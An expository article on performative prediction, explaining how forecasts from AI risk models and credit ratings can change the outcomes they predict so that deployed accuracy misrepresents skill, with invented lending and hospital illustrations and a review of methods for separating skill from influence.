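# Measuring the predictive skill of AI systems whose forecasts change the outcome

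## Why an accurate forecast may not be a skilled one

Many AI systems forecast what will happen to particular people. Banks, hospitals, schools and ordinary users act on these forecasts, and their actions can change the outcome. Lending is the usual example. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a bank whose scoring model puts a loan applicant at high risk of default, meaning failure to repay. The bank therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay, and the borrower defaults.

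The default is consistent with both a good forecast and a harmful one. Perhaps the borrower had unstable work and old debts, the forecast reflected this, and the loan would have failed at any interest rate. Or perhaps the borrower would have repaid at the ordinary rate, and the forecast caused the default by raising the rate. Many real cases probably lie in between, with some risk present from the start and some added by the higher rate. The bank's records cannot distinguish these cases because they show this borrower only at the high rate.

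The *score* is the number a system gives a case, usually a predicted probability of the outcome. *Disclosure* means showing the score, or a label that stands for it, to people or systems that can act on it. *Deployed accuracy* is how well scores match the outcomes that occur after disclosure, whereas *skill* is how well they match the outcomes that would have occurred without it.

### Forecasts that bring about or prevent their outcomes

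A *self-fulfilling forecast* is one whose disclosure moves the outcome towards what it predicts. The name goes back to the sociologist Robert Merton, whose *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) told a parable about a solvent bank in 1932. A rumour of insolvency spread, depositors queued to withdraw their money, the queues alarmed other depositors, and the bank failed. Merton contrasted this with predicting the return of Halley's comet, which has no effect on the comet's orbit. He also noticed that the prophet can point to the bank's failure as evidence of having been right all along, which is a problem for track records.

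A *self-defeating forecast* is one whose disclosure moves the outcome away from what it predicts. Merton mentioned this "suicidal prophecy" only in a footnote, but in medicine the purpose of a forecast is often to prevent what it predicts. Fybish and Susnjak compare two hospital models. One estimates a patient's chance of dying, and a high estimate may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. The other estimates the chance that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted, and a high estimate prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. In the hospital's records, the first model can look better than it is, while the second can look worse even though it helped prevent readmissions, as the hospital intended.

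Merton's definition requires the original belief to be false, but the lending case does not, since a borrower can be risky to begin with and riskier still at the higher rate. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, avoids this requirement by using a counterfactual. Suppose a teacher thinks a pupil is gifted, and the pupil does well. The belief helped to create the result if the pupil would have done worse under a teacher who thought them mediocre. Biggs adds that the people involved tend to assume the result would have been the same anyway and the belief merely followed the facts. This assumption is not foolish, because gifted pupils do exist and some banks fail because they really are insolvent.

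Economists argued over whether public forecasting was possible when forecasts change outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the argument to Oskar Morgenstern, who held in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would set off activity that changed the outcome and made the forecast wrong. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, showed mathematically that a public forecast can come true despite its influence. Let $\hat{y}$ be the published forecast and $y = R(\hat{y})$ the outcome that follows its publication, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If $R$ is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal $y = \hat{y}$, where the forecast equals the outcome it causes. But finding such a forecast requires knowing how people respond to forecasts, and its accuracy doesn't show what would have happened if the forecaster had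 published nothing.

Machine learning researchers came to the subject late. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) dates the field to 2020, when Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* for prediction that influences what it predicts. "Performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance carries out an act, as "I apologize" does. Formally, deploying a model $\theta$ produces a data distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ that depends on the model. Ordinary machine learning is the special case in which the distribution is the same for every model.

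This notation lets Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a model's error in two. Let $\phi$ be the model now in use and $\theta$ its replacement. The average error of $\theta$ after deployment is

$$\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) = \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))\big].$$

The first term is the error the new model would make in the world as it stands. The bracket is the change in error caused by the new model's own effect on the world. A developer can lower the total through the first term, which the two researchers call learning, or through the second, which they call steering. An accuracy record contains only the total, so it doesn't show how much of an improvement came from each. In the researchers' account, steering lets a platform push what people consume towards a pattern that suits its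 own aims. They also describe how a recommendation can be self-fulfilling. If a model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the platform displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click.

### The usual measures of accuracy

Calibration and discrimination are two standard ways to grade probability forecasts. *Calibration* is how closely the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the cases given a 20% probability, about a fifth should have the outcome. *Discrimination* is how well the forecasts rank cases with the outcome above cases without it, regardless of the probabilities' exact values. It is commonly measured by the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1.

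A model can rank patients well by risk and still give them inaccurate probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women whose data were not used to develop the model, it reached an AUC of 0.91, but 23% more tumours were malignant than its probabilities implied. Dividing them all by 100 would not change the AUC, which depends only on the order of the probabilities, but it would make women at high risk look safe.

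The *Brier score* takes in both qualities. For $N$ cases with predicted probabilities $p_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, it is the average squared gap:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. Brier (1950) proposed the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. The original version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it gives twice the modern figure.

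A low Brier score may only mean that the events were easy to forecast. Rain in a desert is an obvious case. The remedy is to compare the forecasts with a simple reference that takes no talent, and JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists who specialise in checking forecasts, reserves the word "skill" for accuracy relative to such a reference. The natural choice is the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, as the forecast for every case. The skill score is then

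$$\text{skill score} = 1 - \frac{\text{BS}}{\text{BS}_{\text{base rate}}},$$

which is 0 for forecasts no better than the base rate, 1 for perfect ones and negative for worse ones. Brier's own illustration had ten forecasts with rain on three occasions; the forecasts scored 0.19 and a constant 30% would have scored 0.42, which makes a skill score of about 0.55.

All these measures compare a forecast with what happened, so they reflect the forecaster's knowledge only if the forecast did not affect the outcome. That is a safe assumption for weather. Brier worried that a bad scoring rule might tempt forecasters to report something other than what they believed, but his concern did not extend to forecasts changing the weather. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that machine learning theory adopted the same assumption, treating data as coming from a source that no model's predictions can affect.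 When predictions determine what people do, accuracy "can be a paradoxical notion", according to *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022).

Calibration shows most clearly how badly the measures can mislead. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, considers a very demanding form of it, in which forecasts must match outcomes on average within every group of cases that any test could pick out. When forecasts do not affect outcomes, a predictor that passes all such tests gives the true probability for each case, and no predictor using the same information can beat it. Perdomo constructs a situation with influence in which a predictor passes every test but explains none of the variation in outcomes. Its squared error is at least as large as any rival's, when each rival is judged on the outcomes it would itself bring about. Perdomo notes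 that an observer who saw only the data might take it for a great predictor with no influence. The construction is a mathematical possibility and does not establish how often deployed systems come near it, but it does show that skill cannot be inferred from good calibration on deployed outcomes.

### Credit ratings

Credit ratings had this problem long before machine learning did. A rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay. S&P Global Ratings, Moody's and Fitch dominate the rating of companies, governments and their bonds, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. S&P's scale runs from AAA down through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and CCC to D, for borrowers in default, with plus and minus signs for finer steps. The most important division is between debt rated BBB− or higher, called investment grade, and debt rated BB+ or lower, called speculative grade or "junk".

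Individuals have credit scores instead. The best known in the United States is the FICO score, named after the Fair Isaac Corporation. It usually runs from 300 to 850, with higher scores indicating safer borrowers. A formula computes it from each person's borrowing and repayment records at credit bureaus.

Lenders set their prices according to these grades, and contracts and regulations add further consequences more or less automatically. Some loan agreements contain rating triggers, clauses that raise the interest rate when the borrower's rating falls or allow the lender to demand collateral or early repayment. Many investment funds may buy only investment-grade bonds, so a downgrade below that level can shrink the pool of willing lenders overnight. Insurers generally have to hold more capital against lower-rated bonds, as do banks in many countries. A company that falls from BBB− to BB+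 may therefore have to pay more to borrow within days, even if nothing in its business has changed. Individuals can also be affected, since a lender may refuse a mortgage to anyone below a minimum score.

Credit rating agencies offer default rates by grade as evidence that ratings work, and the figures look impressive. S&P Global puts the share of AAA-rated companies that default within five years at 0.34%. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (Serino and Kraemer, 2025) reports that 130 of the companies that defaulted in 2024 had a rating at the start of the year. Of those 130, all but one were speculative grade, and 97 were in the lowest category, CCC and below.

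S&P Global Ratings summarizes the discrimination of its ratings with the Gini ratio, which it describes as their rank-ordering power. The worldwide one-year ratio for 2024 was 89.4%, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.95 by the usual conversion. Calibration is harder to check because letter grades are not tied to stated probabilities. S&P Global's five-year default rate for AAA structured finance (securities backed by pools of loans) is 3.49%, ten times the rate for AAA companies.

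None of these figures shows how the companies would have fared without their ratings. A low grade raises borrowing costs and can set off triggers, and both make default more likely, so lower grades would have higher default rates to some extent even if the agencies had assigned them at random. The timing of downgrades doesn't show whether they predicted defaults or contributed to them. By the time they defaulted, 91.7% of the companies in Serino and Kraemer's count had fallen to CCC+ or lower, against about three-quarters at the start of the year. Analysts may have seen the trouble coming, or the downgrades may have made it worse. A downgrade may also frighten managers into cutting debt and so prevent a default, which makes a sound warning look like a false alarm. Influence probably doesn't explain the whole gap between AAA and CCC, since companies at the bottom of the scale are often short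 of cash already, but a table of default rates cannot show how much of the gap it does explain.

### Ways to separate skill from influence

Researchers who study ratings have used three designs to separate a rating's predictive skill from its effect on the outcome. A *regression discontinuity* compares the outcomes of cases just above and just below a cut-off score, which are nearly alike but which people treat differently. A *natural experiment* uses an event that changes which ratings people see for reasons unrelated to the cases' risk, such as an agency withdrawing or altering ratings without any news about the borrowers. *Randomized disclosure* reveals the scores of randomly chosen cases and keeps the remaining scores on file as a *holdout*, to compare with what happens to those cases.

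The same designs can be used for AI systems, though they suit some better than others. Risk scores are the most similar to credit ratings. They estimate the chance of default, hospital readmission or, in some American school districts, graduation, and Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the schools use those estimates to direct extra help. Recommenders predict what a user will watch, read or buy, and influence the choice by what they show. Event forecasters give probabilities for elections, wars or economic growth. Their audience may be a whole electorate or market, and each election happens only once, so a researcher has no second group of voters from whom to withhold the forecast.

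## What skill means once a forecast affects the outcome

A bank's records show what each borrower did at only one interest rate. Statisticians describe what is missing with *potential outcomes*. Each case has one potential outcome for every way people might treat it, but only one of them happens. Let $Y(1)$ equal 1 if the borrower defaults when the lender sees the score, and 0 if the borrower repays. Define $Y(0)$, the *withheld outcome*, in the same way for when the system computes the score but nobody sees it, so the lender follows its usual practice.

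Now take all the borrowers with the same score $s$. The share who would default if nobody saw their scores is $m_0(s) = E[Y(0) \mid S = s]$. The *disclosure effect* is the average change that disclosure makes, $d(s) = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid S = s]$. When the lender sees every score, the default rate in its records is

$$m_1(s) = m_0(s) + d(s).$$

Default records show only the combined result of the borrowers' underlying risk and the lender's response to the score. If 30% of the borrowers with a predicted default risk of 30% do default, the score may have had no effect. The system could also have badly underestimated the risk. Perhaps 45% would have defaulted without the lender's response, which happened to bring the rate down to the forecast.

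Skill depends on $m_0$ alone. The Brier skill score from the previous section makes this explicit, because for any set of outcomes with rate $m(s)$ at score $s$ it works out as

$$\text{skill score} = \frac{\text{Var}(m(s)) - E[(s - m(s))^2]}{\bar{m}(1-\bar{m})},$$

where $\bar{m}$ is the overall rate. The variance rewards a system for sorting cases into groups whose risks really differ, and the subtracted term is a penalty for attaching the wrong numbers to those groups. With $m = m_0$ the formula measures skill. With $m = m_0 + d$ it measures deployed accuracy, and $d$ can raise or lower both terms.

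Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, use nearly the same split. Their "baseline predictor" is the expected outcome given a case's features when nobody publishes the prediction, and they call the distortion from publishing it "performative bias". They also show why an alarm should target the withheld risk. Suppose a treatment brings any patient's risk down to a known level, and doctors treat whenever the score exceeds that level. Scores equal to the withheld risk then minimize bad outcomes, with no more treatments than that requires.

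There is a case for grading forecasts on deployed outcomes instead. An investor choosing a bond wants to know whether the company will pay, even if the rating itself affects whether it does. Moody's seems to aim for this kind of accuracy. *Credit Rating Inflation and Firms' Investments* (Goldstein and Huang, 2020) quotes a document in which Moody's says that its ratings allow for the effect of a rating action on the issuer's access to markets. But a forecaster can also do well on deployed outcomes by steering people, so deployed accuracy is weak evidence that the forecaster knew anything. Perdomo proves that accurate prediction in this sense is always achievable, however forecasts affect events, and that the resulting predictions are often undesirable.

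### What "withheld" means

People still act on a case when a model's score is withheld. Doctors, for example, treated patients before they had risk models and would continue to do so without them. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without its predictive model. For pretrial detention in American courts, that would be the judge's own discretion. For housing vouchers, it would be a set of priority categories that mix concern for health with a preference for local ties and older ideas about who deserves help.

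So $m_0$ depends on where a system is used. Two hospitals could have identical patients, some of whom have a 30% risk of readmission without follow-up care. In one hospital, experienced nurses already recognise these patients and arrange care that cuts the risk to 10%. In the other, nobody notices them. A model that gives them all 30% is right about outcomes when the forecast is withheld in the second hospital but wrong in the first, although its formula is the same. Defining skill by the outcome under no treatment would remove this dependence, but usual practice is the better baseline for deciding whether to disclose a score, since it is what the hospital would go back to. Usual practice can change, though, because doctors who have relied on a score for ten years may no longer judge patients as they did before they had it.

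Withholding one score also differs from withholding all of them. If a hospital has twenty follow-up places and gives them to the patients with the highest scores, a patient with no score competes for whatever is left. A lender may even treat a missing score as a bad sign. If the hospital hides every score, patients compete for places as they did before scoring began. Statisticians call it *interference* when one case's treatment affects another's outcome. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, note that under interference, changing one person's prediction can affect that person differently from deploying a new model for everyone, even if the new model gives them the same prediction. A test that hides a few scores therefore estimates what happens to people without scores while the system still scores everyone else.

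Measuring a model's accuracy only on its existing users can also mislead. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app whose predictions affect both its existing users and the wider population of potential users. In their worst case, the existing users fulfil the predictions while the population defies them, so the model looks accurate in the sample but fails in the population. They prove limits on how far error in the sample can differ from error in the population, and find a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

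### Two illustrations

The invented numbers below show how much skill and deployed accuracy can differ. Each example has 1,000 cases, half scored 10% and half scored 30%.

| Illustration | Score $s$ | Withheld rate $m_0$ | Disclosure effect $d$ | Deployed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random credit scores | 10% | 20% | −10 points | 10% |
| Random credit scores | 30% | 20% | +10 points | 30% |
| Effective treatment | 10% | 10% | 0 | 10% |
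| Effective treatment | 30% | 30% | −20 points | 10% |

In the first illustration, every borrower would have a 20% chance of defaulting at the lender's ordinary interest rate. The system has no information about the borrowers and assigns each one a low-risk or high-risk score at random. The lender trusts the scores and sets interest rates accordingly. Lower rates reduce the default rate of the low-risk group to 10%, and higher rates raise that of the high-risk group to 30%.

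The lender's records now contain 50 defaults among the borrowers with low scores and 150 among those with high scores. The AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one defaulter and one borrower who repaid, in which the defaulter has the higher score, with ties conventionally counted as half. Of the 200 defaulters, 75% had the high score, and of the 800 borrowers who repaid, 56.25% had the low score. The defaulter therefore has the higher score in 0.75 × 0.5625 = 42.2% of pairs. The two scores are equal in another 46.9%, so the AUC is 0.422 + 0.469/2, or about 0.66.

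The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and their Brier score also looks respectable. The average squared error is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09 among borrowers scored at 10% and 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 among those scored at 30%, for an overall mean of 0.15. A constant forecast of 20% would have scored 0.16, so the skill score on deployed outcomes is 1 − 0.15/0.16, or about +6%.

This skill disappears on withheld outcomes. Both groups default at 20%, so the scores do not distinguish borrowers who default from those who don't, and the AUC is 0.5. The squared error is 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.17 for the low scores and 0.2 × 0.7² + 0.8 × 0.3² = 0.17 for the high ones. The lender would have had a lower error, 0.16, by giving everyone the base rate, so the skill score is 1 − 0.17/0.16, or about −6%.

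The second illustration shows the opposite error, in which a useful model scores badly once it is deployed. Half of a hospital's patients have a 10% risk of readmission under usual care and half have a 30% risk, and the model assigns each patient the correct risk. By the same arithmetic as before, its withheld AUC is about 0.66 and its withheld skill score is about +6%. The hospital then gives extra care to everyone with the high score, which cuts their risk to 10%. Each group now has 50 readmissions, so the scores no longer distinguish patients who are readmitted from those who are not, and the deployed AUC is 0.5. The average squared error is 0.09 for the low scores and 0.1 × 0.7² + 0.9 × 0.3² = 0.13 for the high ones, with a mean of 0.11. The base rate has fallen to 10%, and a constant forecast of 10% would have scored 0.09, so the deployed skill score is about −22%. A hospital that chose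 between the two systems by deployed accuracy would therefore choose the lottery, even though the model prevented 100 readmissions.

### Why more data do not help

Another lender might have borrowers whose risks really are 10% and 30%, a system that identifies them, and staff who ignore the scores. Its records would match those of the lender with the random scores, default for default, even with a million borrowers. Statisticians call a quantity *not identifiable* when it has different values in two states of the world that produce the same data. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of $m_0 + d$ but does not help separate $m_0$ from $d$.

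If a score is a fixed function of borrowers' other details, such as income and job history, an analyst can't compare similar people who had different scores, because there are none. Suppose the system predicts a 30% chance of default for everyone who has been in their job for less than a year and 10% for everyone else. The higher default rate among people with new jobs could come from the new jobs or from the interest rate that follows the score. The analyst can't tell which from the records, because everyone with a new job also got the higher score.

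Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove this formally. Let $\mathcal{M}(x, \hat{y})$ be the expected outcome for someone with features $x$ if the system were made to predict $\hat{y}$. When a fixed formula $f$ produces every prediction, the data show this function only at the points where $\hat{y} = f(x)$. A function that ignores the prediction, $h(x, \hat{y}) = \mathcal{M}(x, f(x))$, fits the data equally well. The prediction affects the outcome under $\mathcal{M}$ but not under $h$, and no amount of data generated by $f$ is enough to tell which function is correct. Boeken and colleagues prove the corresponding result for withheld outcomes. Without further assumptions, features and outcomes from a period when the system was in use do not determine what would have happened without it.

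The problem also breaks the common engineering fix of adding the prediction to the data as another variable and training a new model to estimate its effect. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried this on American census data, simulating the effects of prediction so that they knew the true answer. The original predictions came from a fixed linear formula. Even with 200,000 cases, the new model attributed the whole outcome to the prediction, including the part that came directly from people's features. When the prediction formula changed, the new model performed worse than one that had ignored the predictions.

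Retraining on fresh records can hide the problem or make it worse. In the first illustration, suppose the lender's system had taken its "random" scores from the last digit of each account number. A model retrained on the resulting defaults would learn to associate odd account numbers with default, and would reproduce the old scores. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model *performatively stable* when it is the best fit to the data it generates, and compare such models to echo chambers. Where action prevents the outcome, retraining can undo the benefit. Boeken and colleagues simulate an alarm that cuts the rate of a bad outcome from about a half to about 3%. A model retrained on data from the months when the alarm worked learns that the high-risk cases are safe and stops raising the alarm, and the rate returns to about a half.

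*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes randomly assigning each person one of two predictions before a model goes into use, then testing whether outcomes differ between the two groups. In the paper's simulations, the test could miss a very small effect even with 10,000 cases in each group. More cases would eventually reveal the effect, because random assignment breaks the link between a person's features and their prediction. More cases would not solve the problem if an ordinary model assigned the predictions, because, as the paper points out, outcomes would differ between the groups for any model with some skill, even one with no influence on outcomes.

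### Conditions that recover the effect of a prediction

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give three conditions under which ordinary records identify $\mathcal{M}(x, \hat{y})$. For all three, they assume that a prediction affects only the outcome of the person it concerns, that it leaves people's features unchanged, and that the organisation recorded its predictions. Standard research datasets rarely include those predictions.

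Randomness in the predictions is the most dependable of these. Some organisations, for instance, add random noise to protect privacy, so people with the same features receive different predictions and an analyst can compare their outcomes. The comparison covers only predictions that such people had some chance of receiving, so the analyst cannot tell from it what would happen if the system gave a very safe borrower a very bad score. A small amount of noise was enough in the census simulations. Deliberate noise is harder to arrange in lending because it would mean charging people random interest rates, and the three researchers note that regulation is an obstacle.

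The second condition relies on a mismatch in complexity. Suppose the outcome depends on one feature and on the prediction, both in straight lines, so that $y = \alpha x + \beta\hat{y}$ on average, while the prediction itself follows a curve, $\hat{y} = \xi x + \gamma x^2$. Substituting one into the other gives

$$y = (\alpha + \beta\xi)x + \beta\gamma x^2.$$

The analyst knows $\xi$ and $\gamma$ from the system's formula. Any curvature in the outcomes must come from the prediction, so dividing that curvature by $\gamma$ gives $\beta$, and $\alpha$ follows. If $\gamma$ is zero, the analyst can recover only the sum $\alpha + \beta\xi$. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues expect the mismatch in complexity to be common because modern models are usually more complex than what they describe. That seems optimistic for a model trained to imitate the relation between features and outcomes, because the better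 it does so, the less mismatch remains. If the direct effect of $x$ is itself curved, the analyst will wrongly attribute that curve to the prediction and won't be able to detect the mistake from the records.

The remaining condition applies when the system gives out labels such as "high risk" and "low risk". A regression discontinuity then estimates the label's effect on people near the cut-off. Extending that estimate to everyone requires also assuming that a person's features and label contribute separately to the outcome, so that the label has the same effect on a very safe borrower as on a doubtful one.

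$\mathcal{M}$ compares outcomes under different disclosed predictions, so even a perfect estimate of it does not give $m_0$, which describes outcomes when no prediction is disclosed. In the first illustration, an analyst who knew about the lottery could establish that a score of 30% raised the default rate by 20 percentage points compared with a score of 10%. But the data would not include the 20% default rate at the ordinary interest rate. To find that rate, the analyst needs either cases without a disclosed score or a score to which lenders respond exactly as they would to none.

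Boeken and colleagues offer a route to $m_0$ that keeps the system running, provided that the score affects the outcome only through an action somebody can record. The hospital first uses its existing records to estimate the outcome for each kind of patient under each treatment. It then asks doctors to write down the treatment they intend before they see the score, reveals the score, and lets them proceed. Averaging the estimated outcomes over the intended treatments gives the withheld rate,

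$$m_0(x) = \sum_a P(\text{outcome} \mid x, a)\; P_0(a \mid x),$$

where $P_0(a \mid x)$ is the chance that a doctor who has not seen the score would choose treatment $a$. The rate at score $s$ is the average of $m_0(x)$ over patients with that score.

The calculation fails if something missing from the records influences both the treatment and the outcome, such as a doctor's impression that a patient looks frail. It also needs examples of every treatment the doctors would have chosen. The hospital in the second illustration gives extra care to every patient with a high score, so it has no examples of what happens to these patients without it. The simulation by Boeken and colleagues lacks the same data. Their method recovers the withheld risk by extending a curve fitted to low-risk cases, which works because the curve has the right shape, but a real hospital couldn't check that.

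### How a rating can justify itself

The illustrations assumed that lenders' prices would make a score come true. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) shows how this can happen when everyone involved is rational and the rating agency cares only about accuracy.

The model has a firm and a rating agency. The firm's cash flow fluctuates randomly, and everyone can see it. The interest payments on its debt rise when the firm's rating falls. Loans with rating triggers work this way, and so in effect does short-term debt that a firm must keep renewing. In a 2002 Moody's survey, 87.5% of firms reported rating triggers in their financial contracts.

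The firm's owners decide when to default. When cash flow is low, they may keep paying the coupon with their own money in the hope that it recovers, but below some level that hope is no longer worth the money and they default. A higher coupon makes waiting more expensive, so they default at a higher level of cash flow.

The agency chooses how much cash flow each rating requires. Its ratings are accurate if each firm's probability of default over a fixed period falls within the range for that firm's rating. If owners give up earlier, a firm with a given cash flow is closer to default, so an accurate agency has to require more cash flow for the same rating.

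A stricter agency gives lower ratings, lower ratings mean higher coupons, higher coupons lead owners to default earlier, and earlier default justifies the strictness. A more lenient agency has the opposite effect at each step, so its leniency is justified too. An equilibrium is a pair of policies, one for the owners and one for the agency, in which each is the best response to the other. There can be several equilibria because each side responds to a change in the other's policy by moving in the same direction. Manso calls the one with the highest ratings and fewest defaults the soft-rating-agency equilibrium, and the one with the lowest ratings and most defaults the tough-rating-agency equilibrium.

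Manso's numerical example has two ratings, and the high one means a default probability below 20%. The firm's cash flow tends to return to an average of 1. After tax, the coupon is 0.75 with the high rating and 1.3 with the low one, so a firm with average cash flow can afford only the first. Manso finds three equilibria. Some firms have enough cash flow for the high rating under the soft policy but not under the tough one. If the agency is soft, such a firm pays 0.75 and its default probability is below 20%. If the agency is tough, the same firm pays 1.3 and its default probability is 20% or more. Either rating would therefore prove accurate, even when checked against a complete record of defaults.

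Multiple equilibria can arise only if ratings influence the outcome, and even then they do not always arise. If the coupon is fixed whatever the rating, the agency is only an observer and there is one accurate policy. There is also only one when ratings affect the coupon but cash flow follows a geometric Brownian motion, a standard model in which cash flow changes by random percentages and has no tendency to return to an average.

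When several policies are accurate, an agency cannot choose between them on accuracy alone, but the choice still matters. In the example, bankruptcy destroys a fifth of a firm's assets. The present value of the expected loss is close to zero under the soft policy and about 10% of the value of the firm's assets under the tough one. Bankruptcy is the only source of waste in the model, so the soft policy is best overall. Manso concludes that agencies should care about the borrower's survival as well as accuracy, but put accuracy first. A small fee that the firm pays for as long as it survives would give agencies an incentive to care about its survival.

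The proposal is a qualified defence of letting borrowers pay for their own ratings, which critics blame for inflated grades. Manso argues that a small fee will not tempt an agency whose business depends on its reputation. He acknowledges evidence that agencies favoured large issuers of mortgage-backed securities, a market with few customers. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, find that agencies are slower to downgrade firms when a downgrade would raise the firms' borrowing costs. Agencies might do this out of concern for the firms' survival, but the effect is stronger for their most profitable clients, which looks more like a conflict of interest. Manso also notes that if owners could choose between investments, a tough agency might sometimes do more good than a lenient one.

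Rating agencies have struggled with the circularity. In December 2001, days after the collapse of Enron, an energy company with several rating triggers, Standard & Poor's explained why it did not usually count triggers in its ratings: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". Manso replies that ignoring triggers must produce inaccurate ratings, since two otherwise equal firms will default at different times if only one has triggers. Moody's announced in 2002 that it would test whether firms could survive their own triggers. A firm can fail such a test and still deserve a high rating, because the test measures what would happen under the tough policy.

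In this model, a slight rise in interest rates may eliminate the soft equilibrium, leaving only the tough one. The firm's rating then falls several steps at once or the firm defaults immediately, which analysts call a credit cliff. In a default record, this would look like a sudden forecasting failure by an agency whose ratings were accurate before and after. Competition between agencies can also determine which equilibrium survives. With two agencies, only the tough equilibrium survives if contracts set the coupon by the lower rating, and only the soft one survives if they use the higher. Manso cites a check of 50 loan contracts in which 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average.

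Unlike the lender's lottery, Manso's agency uses information about the firms. Under either policy it ranks them by cash flow, which would affect default at any fixed coupon, so its ratings would keep some skill if lenders never saw them. How much is harder to say, because the loan contract ties the coupon to the rating. If the rating were withheld, some other rule would have to set the coupon, and $m_0$ would depend on that rule.

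### Ratings that coordinate investors

A rating can influence default even if it contains no information of its own. *Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms* (Boot and Milbourn, 2002) models a firm that can choose between a safe and a risky project after borrowing. Investors cannot see the choice. If they expect the risky project, they demand a high repayment. That makes the risky project more attractive to the owners, who keep the gains if it succeeds and repay nothing if it fails. If investors expect the safe project, they accept a lower repayment and the owners choose the safe project. Under certain conditions, the owners choose whichever project investors expect.

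A credit rating can determine whether a firm chooses safety or risk. If enough of the funds that may buy only highly rated bonds lend cheaply because of a good rating, safety becomes the firm's best choice, and other investors can see this and lend on similar terms. The rating serves as a *focal point*, something that lets people coordinate because everyone expects everyone else to notice it. Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits (2006) gives this account and also describes a role for the agency's "credit watch" procedure, in which an agency considering a downgrade warns the firm, and the firm can keep its rating by promising to correct its course. Basu and Sun (2022), in *The Power and Influence of Rating Agencies with Insights into Their Misuse*, applies the idea to country rankings such as the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index. If investors choose a country because it ranks highly, their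 investment can make the ranking accurate in retrospect.

Skill is hard to define when a rating acts as a focal point. What would have happened without the rating depends on what investors would have believed without it, and in this model they could have held either belief. $m_0$ therefore has no single value until the researcher specifies how beliefs would have formed. An actual period without ratings would supply a value, but only for the beliefs investors happened to hold at the time.

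Goldstein and Huang add an agency with a motive to inflate ratings. It earns more from high ratings but is penalized heavily if it gives one to a firm that fails immediately, so it refuses the worst firms and gives high ratings to many of the rest. A high rating is therefore too generous but still informative, because it rules out the worst firms. Creditors respond by lending at lower rates. Some firms that were already fairly sound now have more to lose and move to safer investments. Others that would have defaulted get enough money to "gamble for resurrection", meaning that they make risky investments with poor expected returns because only a large gain can save them. The average disclosure effect of a high rating could therefore be close to zero even if the rating changed the outcome for many of the firms that held it.

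## What accuracy records of deployed systems can and cannot show

A hospital that runs a risk model usually logs its scores, the treatments staff gave and each patient's outcome. To check whether the model still works, analysts tend to compute its AUC from this log and compare it with an earlier figure. The most detailed evidence on what this check misses comes from medicine, where researchers have closely followed several models in use.

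### When accuracy holds up but patients do worse

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients while its AUC stays level or rises. Their example is a hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who were benefiting from it.

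In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without. While the hospital treats everyone, the model's AUC is 0.60. When the hospital stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, overall survival falls from 50% to 40%, and the AUC rises to about 0.71.

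The proof covers a deliberately simple hospital that used to treat everyone or no one. The model sorts patients into two groups, and the hospital now treats only one of them. The mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment changes, so only that group's outcomes can change. The AUC rises if the two groups' outcome rates move further apart. When staff reserve a treatment for patients with a good prognosis, the AUC cannot fall as long as the treatment harms nobody. This result does not depend on the model's AUC before launch, so a good validation study offers no protection.

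Under these assumptions, an analyst who knows the old policy can work out what a change in AUC means for patients:

| Who gets the treatment now | Whom the hospital treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
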